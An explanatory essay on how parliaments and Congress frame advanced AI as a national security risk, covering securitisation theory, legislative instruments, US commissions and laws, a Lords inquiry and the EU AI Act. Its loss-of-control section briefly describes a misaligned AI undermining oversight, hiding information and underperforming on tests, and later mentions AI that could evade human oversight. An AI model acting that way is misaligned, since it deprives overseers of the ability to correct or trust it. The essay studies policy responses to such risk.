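# How parliaments treat advanced AI as a security risk

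## What a legislature can do about a security risk

Legislatures in Britain, the United States, Australia and the European Union have begun to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a national security issue, a term that once mainly covered wars, spies and terrorism. Members have raised it in debates, open letters, committee reports and bills, and a few of their measures have become law. They often describe the danger in stronger terms than their governments will accept.

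In security policy, the executive (ministers in Britain and Australia, the president and federal agencies in the United States) holds most of the information and usually acts first. The standard justification, which *Legislatures and Foreign Policy* traces back to Locke and Tocqueville, is that security decisions belong to the executive because they need speed and sometimes secrecy. Some parliaments willingly leave security policy to the executive, while others try to control it and fail. Even the Commons defence and foreign affairs committees struggle with highly classified material, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *Effective parliamentary scrutiny of foreign defence and security policy* (2025).

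With AI, some members have gone first. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans across most fields. They called it a "national and international security threat". Fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service signed, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported, and the government said that it did not support the bill. In Washington President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Several senators of his own party, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn among them, have pushed for action all the same, as Rob Wiblin noted after the November 2026 elections. (Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000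 Hours, a careers-advice organisation much concerned with AI risk, and he argues openly for slowing the technology down.)

Part of the explanation may be that governments know less about AI than about other threats, because the companies hold the models and the test results. In the Commons that September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a newspaper report that the American firm Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's testers, the AI Security Institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that an Anthropic researcher wrote publicly the same day that AI could kill everyone. In a field like that, a minister's private briefing gives less of an advantage over a backbencher. Deference had also weakened before AI became an issue. Neal's *Security as Politics* points to the debates on Iraqi weapons in 2003 and on intervention in Syria in 2013 as signs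 that members outside government no longer take intelligence assessments on trust.

The gap has since narrowed in Britain. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that he wants other governments to agree to, but they do not include a ban on superintelligence.

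### Frontier AI, superintelligence and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose model can write a program, draft a contract or look for a flaw in a bank's network, unlike software built for a single job, such as reading X-rays. The systems that count as frontier AI change as newer models overtake older ones. A law on frontier AI therefore has to set a threshold, in computing power or measured ability, or leave a regulator to set one.

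Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, can loosely mean AI that is better than humans in most fields. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, defined it more strictly in January 2026, as AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. The difference matters when a bill proposes to prohibit superintelligence, and the bills now before legislatures do not share a definition.

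Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Library's briefing, which draws on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, describes a passive and an active route to it. In the passive route, people stop supervising the system because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competitors who automate more are beating them. In the active route, the system undermines oversight. It may do so because someone designed it to, or because its developers specified a goal badly and it pursues something they never intended, which researchers call misalignment. A misaligned system might hide information or underperform on tests when that serves its goal.

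People still disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the briefing, experts agreed that AI systems at the time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, the risk would become significant. Official warnings have since become stronger. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs in November 2026, the AI Security Institute said it believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, though it stressed its uncertainty. The institute also found no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. There is also no agreed test for when control has been lost. RAND, a research organisation that the British government commissioned to study such emergencies, recommended in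 July 2025 that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

### Who declares a threat, and to whom

Security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to the safety of the state or its people, and so as a reason for exceptional priority or powers. The idea comes from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody declares it one and an audience accepts the declaration; danger alone is not enough. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison of the declaration to a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship, where saying the words performs the act. The comparison only partly fits, because a minister who declares a threat and convinces nobody has achieved very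 little. Later scholars have criticised this tension between treating the declaration as an act in itself and requiring an audience to accept it.

*'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research that followed, divides a security claim into five parts: the actor who makes it, the supposed danger, whatever is endangered, the audience, and the measures the claim is meant to justify. In the September 2026 letter, the actors are the signatories, the danger is superintelligence, Britain and the wider world are endangered, the audience is the prime minister, and the measures are a ban and an international agreement.

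That last part reverses the usual roles. In the best-known British case, the prime minister made the claim and Parliament was the audience. *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008), Roe's study of the decision to invade Iraq, distinguishes two stages: identification, in which an audience such as the public gives moral support to the idea that a threat exists, and mobilisation, in which parliament gives formal support to extraordinary means of dealing with it. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the public but went to war with the consent of the Commons, so formal support counted for more than moral support.

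Parliaments matter to this kind of politics because modern governments seldom act outside the law in an emergency. Floyd observes in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* that they ask for new law instead. When members of a parliament raise the alarm, though, they need somebody else's consent. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses the term "enabling audience" for the audience whose assent finally allows someone to act. For a British backbencher that is normally the government, while a member of Congress needs the assent of many colleagues and, in most cases, the president.

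Securitisation theory is vague about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. One scholar sensibly proposed looking for a change in policy, but policies change gradually and for several reasons at once. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, argues that securitisation explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what institutions then do with it. People also disagree about whether it is wise to use the language of security at all. Its appeal to campaigners is clear. A commentator in The Jakarta Post argued that once AI counts as a national security issue, policymakers become more willing to restrict it despite the economic cost.

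### The control, misuse and rivalry frames

Politicians who call AI a security threat can mean quite different things by it.

In the control frame, the threat is the AI system itself. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, used this frame in October 2025 when he spoke of future risks from autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

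The misuse frame treats people who use AI to do harm as the threat. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He inferred this from the speed and nature of the activity. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible.

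In the rivalry frame, the threat is a foreign state's lead or leverage. Trump, for example, has made winning the AI race against China a top national and economic security priority.

A single speaker can frame AI risk in several ways at once. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, warned in a letter on the AI Security Institute that risks might come from malicious actors misusing models and also "from the models themselves". His government had renamed the institute in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", to reflect its focus on risks with security implications. The older government paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already listed cyberattacks and chemical weapons alongside the fear of losing control, so the new name changed the emphasis more than it changed the list of risks.

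The frames matter because they lead to different policies. Someone worried about misuse will want testing, safeguards and better cyber defence. Fear of losing control of AI can favour slowing its development, while fear that China will build it first can favour speeding it up. A few measures, such as stronger controls on exports to China, suit people with either fear. Wiblin thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for these controls. He wants them partly because they would strengthen the American position in negotiating an AI treaty with Beijing, but a senator who wants the United States to win the race can also vote for them.

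### The instruments, from a question to a law

Parliamentary questions are the weakest instrument. By custom a minister must reply, but the reply need not be informative. According to the British Foreign Policy Group, ministers and civil servants "would prefer not to answer any questions about anything, ever". Still, in reply to Davey's question, the prime minister said on the record that AI "poses risks to our national security", which his critics can now quote against him.

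A debate makes a minister defend a position at length. DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces, points out that members usually enjoy legal immunity for what they say in the chamber, so a debate can make public information that nobody could safely publish elsewhere. Many debates end without a vote. The most careful evidence on what members do in debates comes from the related field of counter-terrorism. *I am somewhat puzzled* examines all 27 debates between 2002 and 2014 on adding groups to Britain's list of banned terrorist organisations. Members asked why the ban was being proposed now, what criteria had been used, how the ban would work, what it would lead to, and why other groups had not been banned. Ministers had to justify and clarify their decisions each time, and Parliament approved every addition.

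A signed statement has no standing in parliamentary procedure and doesn't compel anyone to act. It ranks above a debate only because it attaches names to a position, so ministers can count the supporters and see which parties they come from. One could reasonably rank it last.

A committee inquiry is more substantial. In Britain, a cross-party select committee takes evidence and publishes recommendations. The government by custom replies in writing, but it may reject every recommendation. The hearing can matter more than the report. Burnham disclosed the AI Security Institute's warning at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other committees, and he asked the institute to publish its letter the same afternoon.

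An amendment changes a bill that is already under consideration, and has the same legal force as the rest of the text if the bill passes. After the attack on the pensions department, ministers promised to amend their own cyber security bill to commit them to reviewing whether its rules should cover government services. Parliament cannot amend some measures, such as the orders that ban terrorist groups, which each House must approve or reject as written.

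A private member's bill comes from a member who is not a minister. Under the Ten Minute Rule, for example, a backbench MP may make a short case for a new law. The bill has no legal force unless it passes, and it seldom passes without government help. But it can force the government to state its position, as in September 2026, when the government said that a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach.

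A legislature can pass an Act that requires the government to report by a set date, so that it doesn't have to rely on ministers' goodwill. Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about the AI Security Institute, but a successor could drop that promise without breaking any law. An Act can also require companies to report. The British cyber security bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would fine those that don't meet its requirements. Wiblin sees signs of wide support in Congress for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. However, a report with little detail may be enough to satisfy such a duty.

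A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, with a penalty for refusal. It is especially useful for AI because it reaches private firms. Wiblin says Congress should demand to know under oath, among other things, which models the leading companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they ran safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. British committees can also summon witnesses and papers, but they have no practical way to punish a private person who refuses. Both powers only provide information, and someone must still decide how to act on it.

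Only legislation can set rules that everyone must follow. It can ban a technology, create a regulator, fund a testing body or give ministers new emergency powers.

### Westminster and Washington

Legislators' ability to pass a bill without government support varies by country. British ministers sit in Parliament and normally lead its majority party, and the government controls most of the time in the Commons. Backbench bills compete for the rest, chiefly a limited number of Fridays, so a bill can have many supporters and still fail. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto and repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. By January 2026 it had published no bill, and Parliament could complain about the delay but had no realistic way to end it. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a committee that she was thinking of specific areas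 and not of "a big all-encompassing bill".

British members who want action on AI rely mostly on persuasion, but a prime minister who has been persuaded can act quickly. In November 2026 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and his government committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. He also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet.

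The president cannot decide what Congress debates, and its committees choose their own inquiries and can issue subpoenas. But passing laws is difficult. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the 2026 elections. They would need four Republican senators to pass an AI bill, and eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that an override would be very hard unless the sponsors weakened the bill until it was not much use.

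To get round the veto, members of Congress prefer to attach a measure to a bill the president would find hard to refuse, above all the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Congress can also increase funding. The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, and Wiblin would use a must-pass bill to raise that. Senators can question, delay or reject the president's nominees for AI posts, though Wiblin rates this as the least important option.

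Australia follows the Westminster pattern, except that its governments often lack a majority in the Senate, which is elected and powerful. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws. The European Parliament has no general right to propose them, but it amends the text and negotiates it with the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

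## Assessments of extreme risk that legislatures ordered or ran themselves

Legislators usually rely on the government to describe a security danger before they act on it, but a legislature that doesn't want to wait can order an assessment or run its own. Congress can pass a law ordering someone to study the danger and report by a fixed date. At Westminster, either House can appoint a committee of its own members to take evidence.

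The sponsors of the three American measures below all relied on including them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). A British parliamentary inquiry is easier to start because it does not need ministers' consent.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, in section 1051 of the NDAA for 2019. Members of Congress chose twelve of its fifteen commissioners. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six committees, which covered defence, intelligence and commerce in the two chambers, chose one each. The secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce one.

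This left the commission fairly independent of the executive, but hardly of the industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other commissioners included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the head of Oracle. Amazon and Oracle both wanted to sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. The commission met largely in private until a privacy group sued it and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

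Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. That mandate largely shaped the commission's final report of March 2021, which focused mainly on rivalry with China. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," the commissioners wrote. They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and American chip-making to stay at least two generations ahead of China's.

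The report runs to more than 700 pages and also covers misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation, at some length. It pays much less attention to AI that people cannot control, which it discusses mostly in connection with weapons. The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would obey one. But they wanted the United States to declare that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Moscow and Beijing.

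Congress began acting on the commission's recommendations before the final report appeared. The commission had been sending them in batches, and several went into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021. That Act made the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy secretary of defense and authorised a steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology. In 2022 Congress put about $52 billion into the American chip industry. The commission had urged this, but so had the chip companies and many members of Congress who wanted a factory in their own state or district. Two of the more ambitious proposals, a technology council under the vice president and an academy to train digital specialists for the government, were not adopted.

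That is a good record for an official commission. The commissioners mostly recommended faster adoption and more money, which surely helped, because the Pentagon, the companies and both parties already favoured both. A commission that told the same companies to slow down would be a harder test of the method.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The next American assessment was much wider, covering risks to civilisation as a whole. In June 2022 senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a bill to set up an interagency committee on those risks. It cleared committee in August. By October the Congressional Record (2022) had printed its text among the amendments to the defence bill. It became law in December as part of the NDAA for 2023, though a stand-alone bill about human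 extinction would probably not have passed within six months.

The final text, now in the U.S. Code, omits the interagency committee. It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to consult senior officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, the FBI and NASA.

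The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Both thresholds are so high that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would fall well short of them, as would most of what normally counts as a threat to national security.

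The definition in the U.S. Code covers AI through a general phrase about "intentional or accidental threats" from the use and development of emerging technologies. Its named examples include pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, but not AI. The phrase fits both the misuse frame and the control frame, since an engineered attack would be intentional and an AI system's escape from its developers' control would presumably be an accident. The rivalry frame does not fit, because the Act's definition does not depend on which country causes the catastrophe or gains an advantage from it.

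The two officials had to report to four congressional committees within a year, by 23 December 2023, and every ten years after that. JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) explained in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States* that the law also orders the government to take measures for prevention, preparation and resilience. They thought no nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of these risks before.

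The officials asked a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security to do the analysis. The resulting report, RAND (2024), covers six dangers over the next thirty years: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND announced it publicly at the end of October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline.

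RAND's researchers found that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably increase further over the next decade. They did not expect supervolcanoes or objects from space to become more dangerous, so the increase must come from the other dangers, which people cause or can make worse. They were concerned that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and pandemics. They also considered whether AI could destabilise governments and infrastructure, or disempower human beings, which is close to loss of control.

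The risk from AI is harder to estimate than the risk from asteroids or volcanoes. Astronomers can count asteroids and work out their orbits, and geologists can date old eruptions, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. An assessment that lists AI beside asteroids therefore gives it official standing as a danger of the same order, but cannot provide a comparable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

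The Act led the executive to put AI on an official list of threats to civilisation, which was more than most governments had done at the time. There is little sign that the list changed policy on AI. The assessment came out a few days before the election that brought Trump back to office, and his administration treated AI mainly as a race to win. A ten-year interval between reports is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI. The next report is not due until December 2033, and most of the AI systems that alarmed legislators in 2026 did not exist when RAND wrote the assessment.

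Congress had also left the assessment to the executive. It set the question and the deadline, but the departments chose who would answer. For the AI commission, Congress chose most of the authors itself.

### The Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence

In December 2025 Congress ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026. The committee's remit includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

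The idea had appeared that July in *S. 2604* (2025), a bill from the Republican U.S. senator Mike Rounds, which would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have led it together, with the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries as members. House and Senate negotiators then put a version with the vaguer name into the compromise defence bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

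The committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess how far adversaries are likely to get, analyse the threats and write policies to reduce the risks, according to Lawfare's summary of the section. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, adds that the committee is supposed to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI. Its task goes further than writing a study because, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out, senior officials will use the committee to formulate Pentagon policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI.

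The section's instruction to study adversaries belongs to the rivalry frame, while its instruction to govern and limit the risks of systems approaching AGI could also cover worries about control. The rest of the Act suggests that Congress had rivalry more in mind. Basumallik and colleagues note that it contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up adoption. One of the protective measures, section 6601, requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on keeping advanced AI safe from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

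Section 1535 deals with AI that nobody has built yet, while other sections deal with systems the Pentagon already has or is about to buy. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1533 sets up a team to write common standards for the testing and security of AI models, and section 1534 sets up a task force on sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which the department can experiment with AI.

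Under the Act, the secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, the members must meet every quarter, and a report must reach Congress by 31 January 2027, according to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. Little is publicly known about what the committee has done. The report is the only product Congress is sure to receive, and the Pentagon may well classify much of it.

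The membership is also a weakness. Senior defence officials know the armed forces and, unlike outside experts, can put a policy into effect. But the same Act requires them to adopt AI faster, so they may be slow to conclude that some of it is too dangerous to use. The 2019 commission had a similar problem with its technology executives, but its hearings and reports were eventually public.

### The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks

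Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, thought the chaotic start of Britain's response to Covid-19 showed how badly the country prepared for disasters, and he suggested a special committee to look at risks of all kinds. The Lords appointed one in October 2020 under James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer. The committee heard 85 witnesses and published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021.

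The committee took evidence on subjects including AI, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. Three of its twelve members, including Rees, declared links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where researchers study AI as a possible cause of human extinction. But none of the 59 numbered conclusions and recommendations at the end of the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* mentions AI. The inquiry matters for AI because of its findings about the government processes for handling any new risk.

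The National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document, is at the centre of that system. It covered around 130 risks in 2020, when an official described it to the committee in evidence published by the UK Parliament. Civil servants write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. They then score how much damage the scenario would do and how likely it is to happen within a set period, and plot the two scores on a grid. Planners use the grid to decide what deserves attention. The public sees a simpler version, the National Risk Register.

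The House of Lords committee's first complaint was that the secrecy around the assessment was unwarranted. Its members had read a version marked Official-Sensitive. Local emergency planners, who have to respond to disasters, said they often had to plan without information that the government already held. The secrecy also meant that few outside experts could challenge the scores. The committee thought that officials sometimes relied on secrecy because they were afraid of criticism.

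Its second complaint was the time horizon, which was then two years. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge, argued that a short period allows a more nuanced and less uncertain account of each risk. But Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has a chance of about 2 per cent over two years and 14 per cent over fifteen. If each assessment looks only two years ahead, the disaster always looks like something the country can safely leave until later, and preparing for it never seems urgent.

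Technology makes this worse because the yearly chance doesn't stay at 1 per cent. A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that officials should also examine the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Frontier AI seems an especially good example, though the House of Lords' summary of this evidence doesn't give it as one.

According to the House of Lords, the likelihood scores could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious attacks, for which statistics seldom exist. Arbuthnot later gave the example of severe solar storms, which do have a history. Officials had treated such a storm as a once-in-a-century event, then changed this to once in two hundred years when more than a century passed without one. Loss of control over AI has no past events on which to base an estimate.

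The House of Lords committee also noticed that the government treated threats and hazards differently. Officials use "threat" for a malicious risk, such as terrorism, and "hazard" for a non-malicious one, such as a flood. Witnesses said that the Ministry of Defence and others who deal with threats try to prevent them, while civil departments put more effort into responding to hazards and clearing up afterwards. The committee urged civil departments to copy the security side's focus on prevention. This is quite good evidence for campaigners who want AI to count as a security issue, because the classification can affect whether anybody spends money on prevention.

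The inquiry's official subject was "disruptive national hazards", and its preferred remedy was resilience, the general ability to absorb a shock and recover. It used none of the three security frames in a pure form. The misuse frame comes closest, because the inquiry warned that people might use new technologies maliciously. Its argument hardly involves China or a machine with aims of its own.

### What the Lords wanted and what the government did

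The main proposal in the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, independent of ministers and headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would audit departments' preparedness and publish its own analysis. The committee also wanted a cabinet-level body on resilience, a spending target, and a presumption that the government would publish the Official-Sensitive assessment unless this would directly endanger national security.

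The committee asked for risk assessments to look five years ahead and be reviewed every year. Fast-changing risks would be reviewed more often, and the most serious, the least likely and the slowest-moving risks would also get a fifteen-year assessment. The committee admitted that Parliament had been too passive in examining risk plans, and proposed a yearly debate and a new joint committee with access to the classified material.

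Ministers replied on 17 March 2022, accepting many of the recommendations and refusing two, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). They accepted the recommendation for a cabinet-level body, which they had already set up. They agreed in principle with the independent office and the chief risk officer and promised to consider both further once other reviews had finished, but they worried that a new office might weaken the accountability of the people already responsible for each risk. They responded to the spending target by agreeing with the principle of investing in resilience and saying that a future strategy would explore it.

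In December 2022 the government published a broader plan, the Resilience Framework, and the House of Lords (2023) debated both documents the following month. The debate was fairly positive. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who had sat on the committee, welcomed a new head of resilience, a dedicated directorate and a promised annual statement to Parliament. Arbuthnot said that the two rejected recommendations had not been central, and he called the framework a good start. But he thought it was "shy" about independent challenge, which had been the purpose of the new office. He was also uneasy that the Treasury intended to keep judging investments as it always had.

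In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), which records the end of that debate, the minister said that the committee's recommendations had informed changes to the classified assessment. She gave equal credit to an external review by the Royal Academy of Engineering from September 2021, before the committee reported. The Cabinet Office said that its own internal reviews had already identified many of the same improvements. Governments often say this, but it may be true. The committee also had some influence that is only hinted at in its report, because its members twice met ministers in private to advise them on amending the assessment.

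A select committee of this kind has little means of following up on its report. The Lords appointed this one for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist when its report was published, according to the House of Lords' page on the committee. Its former members could still ask questions as individuals. During the debate, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted the minister to ask why the government would not look further than five years ahead.

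### AI in the National Risk Register

The next edition of the public register came out in August 2023. It followed the classified assessment much more closely than earlier editions had, so the argument against secrecy had some success. The government also extended the horizon for non-malicious risks from two years to five, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed. The horizon for malicious risks stayed at two years, so planners oddly look less far ahead for deliberate misuse of AI than for floods.

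The 2023 edition of the register listed AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over a long time, such as antimicrobial resistance. Acute risks, which strike as particular events, each get a scenario, a likelihood and an impact score. Officials instead described AI in a short general passage that balanced its opportunities against its dangers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the emphasis on a new "central risk function" to identify and monitor AI risks, an idea from the government's AI white paper earlier that year.

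The January 2025 edition still had no scenario for loss of control. That July the government published its chronic risks separately, in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and included AI among them. AI now has an official place in British risk planning, but it is separate from the list of events for which departments prepare in detail. British committees took up frontier AI as a security question in its own right in 2025 and 2026.

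The chronic label is defensible because the passive route to loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising AI, would be hard to capture in a single worst-case scenario. But the active route, in which a system undermines its overseers, looks more like an acute risk. It could happen quickly, and officials would need to know beforehand who was in charge and what they were allowed to switch off.

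The Lords committee's preferred remedy was for planners to worry less about the causes of disasters and more about the consequences that many of them share, such as a failure of the power grid. This only partly helps with AI. A country that can cope with a blackout after a solar storm can probably cope with one after an AI-assisted cyberattack. But a solar storm ends by itself, and general resilience does little against an AI system that keeps acting while people try to repair the damage.

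## The European Parliament and the most powerful models in the AI Act

The European Parliament helped write binding rules for the companies that build frontier AI, as part of the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The assessments in Washington and London, by contrast, ended in reports that governments could use or ignore. Under co-decision, the EU's usual legislative procedure, both Parliament and the Council must agree on a law's text before it can pass. This veto gives Parliament more bargaining power than a House of Lords committee or a British backbencher has.

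### From the first proposal to the December deal

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It adapted the checks that EU product-safety law requires companies to complete before they sell a product (*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for risky ones such as hiring, and left most others almost unregulated. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that a general-purpose model fits badly into such a scheme because it has no particular use.

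The governments in the Council agreed on their position unanimously in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). They wanted some of the requirements for high-risk AI to apply to general-purpose systems too, but left the Commission to work out how later. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only days before, so the governments are very unlikely to have written this in response to it.

ChatGPT had more effect on Parliament, which was still working out its own position. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei, a Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal, proposed to classify any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

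Parliament retreated to a narrower plan and adopted it that June. Article 28b of its text set duties for developers of foundation models, which are models that are trained on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks. A developer would have to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to register the model in an EU database before release, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* notes. The reasoning was that a flaw in the model passes into every product built on it, so the developer should look for flaws early.

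*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the retreat to the technology companies. By mid-October 2023 members had recorded 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations, and March was the busiest month. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Voss's argument had merit, and some members may have agreed with him.

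Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in private meetings called trilogues. Parliament's plan already treated foundation models more strictly than other general-purpose AI. By October the Council was reportedly considering tiered rules of this kind, with a new top tier for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors might have had to check these models regularly. Parliament wanted the criteria for this tier in the Act itself, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the Act taking effect.

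On 10 November 2023, France and Germany asked for the approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said he would have given the Act a 10 per cent chance at most as they left. By the following Wednesday he put it at 50 per cent, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

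Italy joined France and Germany in issuing a joint paper. The three countries supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported, and wanted no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI, not in the technology itself, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Microsoft had made much the same argument to the Commission in March. Competitiveness was an obvious motive. France had high hopes for Mistral, a start-up that a former French digital minister was advising, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha.

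On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that proposed a tiered approach and codes of practice for models with "systemic risks". The final talks began on 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours. They reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December. Parliament approved it the following March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

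The final Act replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It sets two levels of duties for developers of these models. Every developer must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation.

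The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities at or near the frontier or a comparable impact on the EU market. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (multiplications and additions). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days to do that many. The same figure appears in an American bill on superintelligence. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

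The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, partly by having people attack it to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

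Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

### How much of this was Parliament's doing

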